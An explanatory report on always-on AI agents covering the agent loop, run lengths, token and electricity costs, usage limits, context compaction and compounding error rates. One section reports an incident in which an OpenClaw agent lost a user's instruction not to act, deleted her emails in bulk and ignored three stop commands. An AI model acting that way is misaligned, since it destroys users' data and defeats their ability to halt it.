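# Always-On AI Agents: Operating Limits, Human Work and Responsibility for Errors

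## What an always-on agent is, and how long agents run today

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. The tools may be a web browser, a company's accounting software or a programmer's command line. An always-on agent can act at any hour without a new request from a person, because a schedule, an outside event or its own periodic check can start it. People use such agents to sort email, monitor servers, review code and do other office work. Researchers have measured them mostly in software development.

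Researchers have no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that files every email by a fixed rule might meet OpenAI's definition because it completes the task on its own, but it would not meet Anthropic's because it doesn't decide how to do the task. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, used stricter criteria. A product had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something in its surroundings, and handle new tasks of a related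 kind.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do, and the request itself.
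2. The model receives this prompt as tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and providers price their models by it.
3. The model generates new tokens. They form either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command to open a file.
4. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
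5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

A turn is one pass through all of this, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Every result stays in the prompt, so the prompt grows with each call and can outgrow the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each document adds 4,000, the prompt reaches 125,000 tokens after thirty documents.

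A permission is a rule about what the agent may do without asking. In Codex, permissions cover which folders the agent may write to, whether it may reach the network, and when it must stop and ask the user. Bolin notes that the sandbox, the closed-off area that enforces these limits, covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

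### Three ways to start without a person

The loop can start without a person typing the first request, most simply on a schedule. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes tasks that a user saves once and that then run hourly, nightly or weekly on the company's servers, even when the user's laptop is closed. An outside event can also start these tasks. For example, a monitoring program can call a task's web address when it detects too many errors, or a programmer can trigger an automatic review by opening a pull request (a proposed change to shared code).

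The periodic self-check is less familiar. *Automation*, the guide to the agent program OpenClaw, calls it a heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, the program has the model check for anything that needs attention. It skips the check if its notes are empty and postpones it if other work is under way. The same scheduler runs ordinary scheduled jobs, but those come with their own instructions, while a heartbeat leaves the model to judge whether there is anything to do.

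"Always-on" therefore refers more to an agent's readiness to start than to continuous work. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat starts 48 times a day, and if each run took one minute, it would work for 48 minutes out of 24 hours.

### One night with an invoice agent

For example, an accounts clerk at a wholesaler might set up an agent to process suppliers' invoices. At 1:07 a.m., the harness starts a scheduled session with the clerk's saved prompt, written weeks earlier, to read the invoices that have arrived since the last run, match each to a purchase order, enter the ones that match and list the rest. The model requests a search of the mailbox, and the harness runs it and adds fourteen messages to the prompt. The model then requests the first attachment and the purchase order with the same number. Because the amounts agree, it requests a new entry in the accounting system. The agent checks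 the other thirteen invoices in the same way. Two show a higher price than the purchase order, and a third has bank details that differ from those on file, which the agent has no permission to change.

During the day the agent could stop and ask, but at night nobody would answer for hours, so the clerk has instructed it to set such cases aside and carry on. The turn is over by 1:20. At eight o'clock the clerk finds a report listing eleven invoices entered, two price differences, and one change of bank details for her to check by telephone.

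She would be wise to open the full transcript now and then. Anthropic warns that the status "Succeeded" on its scheduled tasks means only that the session ended without a reported failure. A blocked network request, a missing tool or a job the agent could not complete appears in the transcript but not in the status.

### The parties, and three senses of answering for an error

The developer built the agent, though often one company makes the model and another the harness. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, here the wholesaler, and the user is the clerk who instructs it. The supplier is an affected outsider, who never chose to deal with an agent and may not know that it is dealing with one. Claude Code's scheduled tasks, for example, act through the user's linked accounts, so the messages they send carry the user's name. Most of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues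 examined do not disclose by default, to users or to third parties, that they are AI. Deployers often lack safety information too, as the same survey found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

If the agent enters £1,450 for a £14,500 invoice, the wholesaler underpays the supplier. Responsibility is deserved blame for that outcome, accountability is the duty to explain and answer for it, and liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty. Each can fall on a different party. The clerk may have to explain the underpayment to her manager, and the wholesaler still owes the supplier the difference, but the fault may lie in how the developer's model handles scanned decimals.

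### How long agents run

The products above can start at any hour, but that doesn't mean they do much work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the most detailed record of single runs. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and time every turn. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other firms use to build on its models. The API sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation, because the company had no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions.

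The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Only the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

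The earlier rise in turn length was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would be expected to produce a jump at each release, so the company infers that users' growing trust and ambition, along with product improvements, also contributed. That seems plausible, but turn length is weak evidence for it, because faster models shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the data show only the net effect.

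In the API sample, software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The sampling inflates software engineering's share somewhat, because a coding agent that edits the same file repeatedly adds a call each time. The sample also includes always-on work. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Automated system checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. The scores mean little except as comparisons between groups, but they are consistent with unattended agents doing mostly harmless chores.

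Only 0.8 percent of the calls in the sample, about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that made 200 calls a night would average one or two irreversible actions a night, though some agents will take many and others none. About 73 percent of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. The company treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

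### Run time and task length

The 45-second figure measures something different from the much longer time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. At the time of the study, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours for a 50 percent success rate. The model itself may finish such a task much sooner, or run for longer and fail. METR also tests models in an idealised setting where nobody interrupts and nothing real is at stake, whereas a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent asks a question or the user steps in.

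Anthropic concludes that people give agents less latitude than the models could handle, though it grants that the two figures are not directly comparable. The gap between five hours and 45 seconds cannot support that conclusion because the figures measure different things. The company's internal data support it better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These data are also limited, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

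### A day of agent work at OpenAI

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for Codex. OpenAI staff carried out the study with two business-school researchers whom the company paid as contractors. They compared people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own workers, and added up how long each person's agents ran in a day. Turns that ran at the same time each counted in full, so one person's total could exceed 24 hours.

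Among OpenAI employees who used Codex on June 11, 2026, the median user had it running for 2.5 hours that day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock. That total had grown by nearly 88 percent since April 7. OpenAI trains its staff to use Codex and doesn't limit how much they use it, conditions that few workplaces share. Outside the company, daily run times were substantially lower, and the median user ran Codex only occasionally. The daily totals are consistent with Anthropic's short turns, since 200 turns of 45 seconds add up to 2.5 hours.

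Much of the difference lies in how many agents people run at once. Johnston and colleagues counted two agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. In the week before June 11, 67.4 percent of business users and 63.9 percent of personal users never ran two at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7 percent never ran two at once, and 28.6 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

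The same study estimated that 2.1 percent of personal users in December 2025 sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 percent. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, calls such estimates directional rather than exact, because a model made them from the requests of 0.1 percent of users. Like METR's horizons, they measure how long the work would take a person, and they include requests whether or not Codex completed them.

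Anthropic timed only turns in interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues left out turns that were not interactive, such as those started by a batch script. Both companies' run times therefore tend to miss the work of always-on agents, such as the wholesaler's 1:07 run. They show that people at their desks mostly use agents in short bursts, but they do not measure how long agents run when nobody is there.

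### Weekends

Pull requests offer a partial check from outside the companies, since work that needs no person should not dip on weekends. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a web page that tracks agent-marked pull requests on the public part of the code-hosting site GitHub, compares average daily volume on weekdays and weekends, but the results differ between its published copies. In a copy with data from May 11 to August 26, 2026, weekend volume is 10.7 percent below weekday volume overall and 10.5 percent below for Claude Code. In a later copy, which Amplifying says covers data through October 28, weekend volume is 2.1 percent lower overall but 1.3 percent higher for Claude Code.

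Claude Code accounts for about two-thirds of the volume and for most of the change between the copies. The other five agents' combined volume falls at weekends by about 11 percent in the earlier copy and 8 percent in the later one. Both copies can be right only if Claude Code produced about 11 percent more pull requests on weekend days than on weekdays during the nine weeks between them. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the older estimates were revised. Amplifying warned in the earlier copy that its numbers could change, and it can only estimate Claude Code's count. The count for GitHub's own Copilot agent is exact, and its weekend drop is nearly the same in both copies, at 22.7 percent in the earlier and 22.1 percent in the later.

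So at least some agents still run roughly during office hours. Pull requests spread evenly across the week would not prove that agents run independently of people's schedules, because a hobbyist who uses an agent on Saturday also produces weekend pull requests.

### Sectors without comparable data

None of these sources gives run lengths for agents in law, medicine or finance, and pull-request counts can't measure weekend activity in those fields. The available figures measure adoption. Johnston and colleagues found that the average legal user on OpenAI's business plans produced 1.9 percent of their AI output through Codex, compared with 26.8 percent for the average engineer. Customer service, sales and e-commerce each make up at most a few percent of Anthropic's API sample, and those figures don't include run lengths either.

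The software pattern may not repeat in these fields. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, which could slow the growth of trust. An agent that worked unattended overnight would then leave people more to check in the morning.

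## Electricity, chips and the cost of running without a pause

Model calls make up most of an agent's bill. Providers run them on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and each call has two stages. The GPU first processes the prompt, handling many tokens at once. For each token it computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses whenever it refers back to that token. The GPU then generates the reply one token at a time. For every new token it must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

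Providers make up for the slow writing by batching, which means processing requests from many customers together so that one fetch of the parameters serves them all. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) measured the effect on electricity use with two small open models. The energy of a query closely followed a simple formula:

energy = (tokens read × energy per token read) + (tokens written × energy per token written)

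As the batch grew from 2 requests to 256, the energy used per token written fell almost in proportion until it reached a small minimum, but the energy per token read did not change. Batching therefore saves much less energy when the work consists mainly of reading, as an agent's work does.

### Why a loop costs more than a chat

The largest published record of agent traffic comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample from the first week of June 2026 that covers 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions and 761 million model calls. The median call had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. Earlier studies of ordinary text requests had found medians of about 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens, so the Copilot calls had about 90 times as much input and roughly twice as much output. The study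 gives its total as 95 trillion tokens in one place and 44.9 trillion prompt tokens in another, so the per-call medians are safer to use. *TraceLab* (2026), a separate analysis of coding agents, also found long contexts and short outputs.

Input grows this much because the harness sends the whole history again at every step. If a run starts with L tokens and each step adds d more, then n calls read this many tokens in total:

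total read = n × L + d × n × (n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. In the previous section's example of thirty documents (L = 5,000 and d = 4,000), the last prompt contains 125,000 tokens, but the model processes about 2 million over all 31 calls, roughly sixteen times as many. A chat user who pasted all thirty documents into one message would pay for the model to process them once.

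Failed steps increase the amount of computing an agent uses. In 9 percent of the Copilot turns, a tool failed and the agent kept retrying. The median such turn took 36 model calls, each with more than 80,000 input tokens, for a total of nearly 3 million. A programmer at a desk might notice the retries and stop them, but at night they can continue until the agent stops trying or reaches a limit.

### What the prompt cache saves

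A provider can avoid most of the rereading by storing the keys and values from one call in a prompt cache and reusing them in the next. The cache works only for text that is identical from the beginning of the prompt onwards, which suits an agent loop because each call only adds text to the end.

Liu and colleagues found that, within a turn, an average of 90 percent of the prompt came from the cache. The average was 55 percent on the first call after the user replied. It dropped to 8 percent if the session had also switched models, because one model cannot use another's keys and values. Compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary, also empties most of the cache.

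The length of the pause explains much of the cache loss between turns. After pauses of less than two minutes, at least 95 percent of the median call's prompt was still in the cache. After pauses of two to ten minutes, the median was about 70 percent, with some sessions keeping nearly everything and others nothing. Beyond ten minutes, it was between 0 and 5 percent. Liu and colleagues infer that the serving systems delete entries after a fixed time without use. That fits the pattern well, but their data come from users' machines and don't show the deletions directly.

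The cache can also fail while an agent is busy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran the same job on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, through two agent programs, pi and Claude Code. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. The service found 92 to 98 percent of pi's input in its cache, compared with 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. With pi's cache rate, Claude Code would have cost about $0.20. Claude Code was not the only cause, because its cache worked on almost every request with the next version of the model. The 23-fold difference comes from one pairing of program and model, but a deployer who never checks the cached share of the bill could miss a similar problem.

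### The cost of an hour

An agent's token cost per hour is

cost = n × [(1 − h) × L × p₁ + h × L × p₂ + T × p₃]

where n is the number of calls in the hour, L the tokens of context in each call, h the share of the context that comes from the cache, and T the tokens written per call. The prices per token are p₁ for uncached input, p₂ for cached input and p₃ for output.

Suppose an agent makes 60 calls an hour, each with 100,000 tokens of context and 1,000 tokens of output, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Each hour, reading 6 million tokens costs $24 without a cache, and writing 60,000 costs $1.20. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the hourly total falls from $25.20 to $13.32 when 55 percent of the context is cached, and to $5.76 at 90 percent.

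Anthropic's *Pricing* still lists $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, but the cache terms have changed. Reading cached text costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, but a twentieth on Opus 5.5. Storing text costs 1.25 times the input price for a five-minute cache and twice the input price for a one-hour cache. The right-hand column below includes these charges, assuming the agent stores all new text in the five-minute cache.

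| Share of context cached | Cached text at a tenth, free storage | Opus 5.5 with a five-minute cache |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25.20 | $31.20 |
| 55% | $13.32 | $15.36 |
| 90% | $5.76 | $5.28 |

In the top row, storing text costs money but the agent never reuses it, so caching would be better switched off. The bottom row is the realistic one for an agent that makes a call every minute without waiting for anyone. A whole hour at 55 percent would be unusual, because that rate applies to first calls after a pause in the Copilot data.

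At $5.28 an hour, an agent that never stopped would cost about $127 a day. Anthropic also charges $0.08 an hour to host a running agent session, which adds little to the total, and doesn't charge for time a session spends waiting. Work that can wait can cost half as much through the company's batch service, which processes large sets of requests without an immediate reply. That discount doesn't apply to hosted agent sessions.

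### Waking on a timer

Agents that wake on a timer make few calls, but nearly all of those calls follow a long pause. OpenClaw checks every 30 minutes by default, while the Copilot caches were almost empty after ten. An agent that reread 100,000 tokens of history at each of 48 daily checks would cost $19.20 a day in input at Opus 5.5's price, even if it never found anything to do.

Most of this cost is avoidable. If the agent starts each check with a fresh 5,000-token prompt, the input costs about $0.96 a day. If it needs the history, the input costs about $1.74 a day with the one-hour cache, provided that each check restarts the hour. Liu and colleagues suggest sending a small request just before the cache expires so that the provider keeps the stored text. With a five-minute cache on Opus 5.5, each such request would cost about $0.02 for 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.50 to store the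 text again, so this saves money for pauses of up to about two hours.

This saving for the customer ties up the provider's memory. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) estimated how much in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, using traces from four Microsoft 365 applications. Because the models were confidential, the researchers assumed the memory layout of an older public model, Llama-2-70B, which uses 327,680 bytes for each token's keys and values. At that size, 100,000 tokens take up about 33 gigabytes, or two-fifths of the memory on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU.

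Microsoft's Deep Research agent answers questions through long series of searches. Keeping every live session in memory would have required an estimated 502 terabytes at the peak, the full memory of about 6,300 H100 GPUs. The model was computing for only 5.6 percent of the time that the memory would have been occupied. Deleting sessions after an hour without use cut the requirement to 141 terabytes and raised the share of calls that had to recompute their context only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent. Both terabyte figures depend on the assumed layout, but the ratio between them does not.

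Few of those sessions resumed after more than an hour, so deleting their caches early did little harm. An agent on a daily schedule always resumes after more than an hour, so it would lose its cache every time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) includes a day of traces from an agent similar to OpenClaw. That agent's sessions also spent far more time idle, with their state still stored, than working.

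More memory would solve only part of the problem, because a large service runs copies of the same model on many groups of machines, and the cache usually stays with the group that built it. When consecutive Deep Research calls went to the same group, 89 percent of the context came from the cache, but Arya and colleagues found that only 29 percent did when the second call went to another group in the same region.

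### Electricity for one task and one day

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the power drawn by a whole server while an agent worked on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real software problems. The agent used Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and ran alone on the server, which had two GPUs. The server drew 1,406 watts on average. The GPUs accounted for 56 percent of that, so studies that measure only GPUs miss a large part of the total. One task used about 0.83 kilowatt-hours (2,989 kilojoules).

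At the same average power, an agent working continuously would use about 34 kilowatt-hours a day, enough for roughly 40 such tasks. An agent that worked 48 minutes a day would use about 1.1 kilowatt-hours, not counting the electricity the server uses the rest of the day.

These figures are high because the agent had the server to itself. While its tools ran, the GPUs were mostly idle, but the processors, fans and power supplies kept drawing power. Luo and colleagues also ran the server as a busy chat service. It drew nearly the same power, 1,375 watts, but generated many replies at once, so it used 0.92 joules per output token, compared with 58 for the lone agent, a 63-fold difference. Dividing the agent's 34 kilowatt-hours a day by 63 gives about half a kilowatt-hour. A real agent on a shared server would use more than that, because its prompts are much longer than the chat prompts and batching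 doesn't reduce the energy needed to read them.

A day of continuous running on this model therefore takes between 0.5 and 34 kilowatt-hours, depending mostly on how fully the provider uses its machines. The range excludes cooling the building, and it could be wrong for the large commercial models because no independent study has directly measured their energy use per task. Luo and colleagues warn that one server and one model may not represent others. There is better evidence that more complex agents use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that this was generally true when it compared several agent designs on three hardware platforms.

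Electricity is cheap for a single customer. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, even 34 kilowatt-hours cost about $5, while the tokens in the example above cost $127 a day. The two figures are for different models, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the price and supply of chips will affect an agent's owner long before the price of power does.

### How scarce capacity reaches the user

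A provider has a fixed number of GPUs at any moment, but demand varies over the day. Copilot's daytime traffic reached four to five times its baseline. A flat monthly subscription gives users no reason to avoid busy hours or stop an agent doing little useful work, so providers ration use in other ways.

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Claude subscriptions. The announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), said that some customers ran Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7" and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. That sum is plausible, because at the list price of Claude Opus 4, a model from that year, the example loop costs about $24 an hour with 90 percent of its context cached, or about $17,000 for a single agent running all month. The limits took effect on August 28, alongside existing limits on each five-hour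 period, and VentureBeat reported that Anthropic expected them to affect about 5 percent of users. A weekly limit most affects agents that never stop, since they run 168 hours a week, compared with about 40 hours in a normal working week.

Peak-hour rules followed, and by the spring of 2026 subscribers used up their five-hour allowance faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, which is early afternoon to evening in Britain. In a statement quoted in Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits*, the company estimated that about 7 percent of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, and advised them to move background jobs to quieter hours. Such a rule suits overnight agents, and it would not have affected the wholesaler's 1:07 a.m. run.

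The rule ended in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on most paid plans and raised API limits for Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had struggled to meet developers' needs and had turned to strict caps and usage-based prices. The deal gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. If every agent occupied a server like the one Luo and colleagues measured, 300 megawatts could power about 213,000 agents at once, far fewer than the 3.2 million people in the Copilot sample. Providers can serve many more agents than that only because agents share machines and most are idle at any given time.

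The relief did not last for every user. From July 20, subscribers to Anthropic's more expensive plans could use its Claude Fable 5 model for only half of their normal allowance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Those on the cheaper Pro plan received a single $100 credit and then had to pay by the token. In late August the company announced that standard weekly limits in Claude Code would rise permanently by 25 percent on September 14. Because a temporary 50 percent increase was in force until then, the change reduced users' limits by 17 percent, according to the company's announcement, quoted in Reece (2026).

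On June 1, 2026, GitHub replaced flat pricing for Copilot with credits based on usage. Under the old system, a short question and an agent session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the extra cost and could no longer sustain this.

Under usage-based prices, the deployer's budget limits how long an agent can run. With a $100 cap, the example agent on Opus 5.5 could run for about 19 hours at 90 percent cached, but only four hours without a cache. If the money or the weekly allowance runs out overnight, the agent stops partway through its work, perhaps without anyone noticing until the office opens. A deployer can give the agent a separate budget so that a loop of failed retries at night doesn't use up the allowance people need the next day.

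### Falling prices and rising use

Token prices have fallen quickly. The example loop, with 90 percent cached, costs $23.85 an hour at Claude Opus 4 prices and $5.28 at Opus 5.5 prices, 78 percent less. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Fable 5 at a third of the cost, and suggests that this competition is why Anthropic kept Fable in its subscriptions. The limits therefore reflect commercial strategy as well as shortage.

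Cheaper tokens reduce the total bill only if use grows more slowly than prices fall, and the available evidence suggests that it doesn't. Among the heaviest Codex users at OpenAI, daily running time rose by nearly 88 percent in about two months. Growth at that pace would cancel a 78 percent price cut in five months, though use elsewhere may grow more slowly. GitHub's change of pricing and Anthropic's repeated limits also suggest that demand has kept up with cheaper and more plentiful computing.

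Agents that run on the user's own computer avoid both token prices and quotas. *AgentStop* (2026) recorded the power use and temperature of an Apple M1 Max laptop while it ran a coding agent on an open model with 30 billion parameters. Power rose sharply whenever the model read its prompt, and the laptop grew hotter as the task went on. The paper cites gains of two to three times a year in what local models can do per watt, but on tasks that did not involve agents. It still describes the efficiency gap between laptops and the cloud as large. Part of that gap will be hard to close, because a laptop with one user has no requests from other users to process in the same batch.

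Small hosted models may be the better alternative for routine checks. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume tasks such as classification, the example loop at 90 percent cached would cost about 16 cents an hour, or less than $4 a day. However, the price per token rises fivefold for any prompt over 100,000 tokens, so an agent would become much more expensive to run if its history passed that length overnight.

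## Memory and accumulated error in long runs

As an agent's history grows, it takes more compute to process and eventually no longer fits in the context window. An agent with a 200,000-token window and 5,000 tokens of instructions can hold about 390 emails of 500 tokens each. To add more, the harness has to remove something from the prompt, and the agent then works from an incomplete record of what it has done and what its user asked for.

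### How an agent carries information forward

The usual remedy is compaction. When the prompt gets close to the limit, the model writes a summary to replace the older messages, so it has to guess which details will matter later. Unless the harness stores the user's instructions separately, the model summarises them too, and "ask me before deleting anything" may become "tidy the inbox". The next compaction summarises that summary. If a detail had a 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 48 percent chance of surviving seven.

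An agent can also keep notes in a file that the harness loads into later prompts. OpenClaw has one called MEMORY.md, and 3DTested reports that its contents survive compaction. Notes can be incomplete, and any mistakes in them are preserved along with the facts. If the wholesaler's invoice agent once wrongly noted that a supplier's prices include tax, it would start every later run with that error.

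External memory is a database or an archive of old transcripts that the agent can search. It can keep everything word for word, but the agent has to search for the right thing at the right moment, and an agent that has lost an instruction has no particular reason to look for it.

These stores hold different kinds of information, and one can work while another fails. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating conversation context, memory of past episodes, a resumable task record and lasting authority as interchangeable. An agent might have an accurate record of which invoices it has processed but have lost the rule about which ones it may enter.

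### The deletion of Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost much of her email in this way. She had been running OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox, where the workflow had gone well, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue then asked the agent to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

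The real inbox was much larger. In a post that Willison reproduced, Yue explained that the inbox's size triggered compaction and the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting old messages in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked it what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. One of its commands included a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. There she ended all the processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

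Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue learned little about this risk from weeks of testing because, by her account, the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A useful trial would have needed enough email to fill the context window several times. Compaction plausibly explains the first deletions, though this explanation rests on Yue's own diagnosis. It doesn't explain why the agent continued after she sent new messages. The harness may have held them until the turn ended, or the model may have received them and kept going.

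The agent later edited its own MEMORY.md. A rule in that file would be harder to lose than one in a chat message, but it would still depend on the model following it. A permission setting that blocked deletion would have worked even if the agent had no memory of the rule.

### How small error rates add up

Agents also make mistakes when they remember everything. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. Then

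probability of success = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that is 95 percent reliable at each step has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, gave Goldman the same figures as an example of how a seemingly accurate system becomes "chaotic". Over 200 tool calls, even 99 percent reliability gives only a 13 percent chance of a perfect run. For a 90 percent chance, the agent could fail only about once in every 1,900 calls.

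The formula fits a chain, such as a software migration in which every stage depends on the one before. But much always-on work consists of separate items. If the invoice agent gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, 200 invoices will contain two errors on average, and the other 198 will still be correct. But an error in the agent's notes turns the separate items into a chain, because every later invoice then depends on it.

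Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If that chance, the hazard rate, is λ, the probability of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The 50 percent time horizon, T₅₀, is the length at which S equals one half, so T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with even odds of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any other success rate q, the horizon is

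T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln 0.5

At 80 percent this gives 0.322 × T₅₀, and at 99 percent about a seventieth of T₅₀.

### METR's horizons against the half-life

METR lists its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. The half-life formula predicts they would be about three times shorter.

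| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life prediction | any | 0.322 × the 50% horizon | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (original suite) | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (larger suite, first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (larger suite) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

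Ord considered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is much further off: the formula predicts that the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes, while METR's estimate is 27 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of 4 hours, which would raise the ratio to at most 0.25. Both ratios are still below the prediction.

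Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, k:

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life formula. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people was about 0.37. At 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. An agent then has a 20 percent chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50 percent horizon, compared with 6 percent under a constant hazard rate.

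Even this doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's ratio, which would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model to have a more human-like value, but Hamilton's fit gave it a value close to those of other agents. Ord called this puzzling and thought noise might be the cause.

### Does the risk really fall during a task?

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if the risk never changes during any task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance. The agent completes 60 percent of one-hour tasks. Squaring that rate predicts 36 percent for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 45 percent (the average of 81 and 9). At four hours it completes 33 percent, compared with a predicted 13 percent. The agent appears to become steadier because almost all the long tasks it completes are easy ones.

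Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, under the curve METR fits, any ratio of a quarter or less is compatible with a constant hazard in every task. All the ratios in the table are a quarter or less.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. In the example above, the agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row 45 percent of the time, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks. These rates are equal whenever each task has a constant hazard, even if the hazard differs between tasks. If double successes are more common than successes on two-hour tasks, the hazard rises during a task, and if they are rarer, it falls.

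When Zhao applied this test to METR's records, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the original suite, the five strongest models all showed a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the larger suite, only three of five did, and the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

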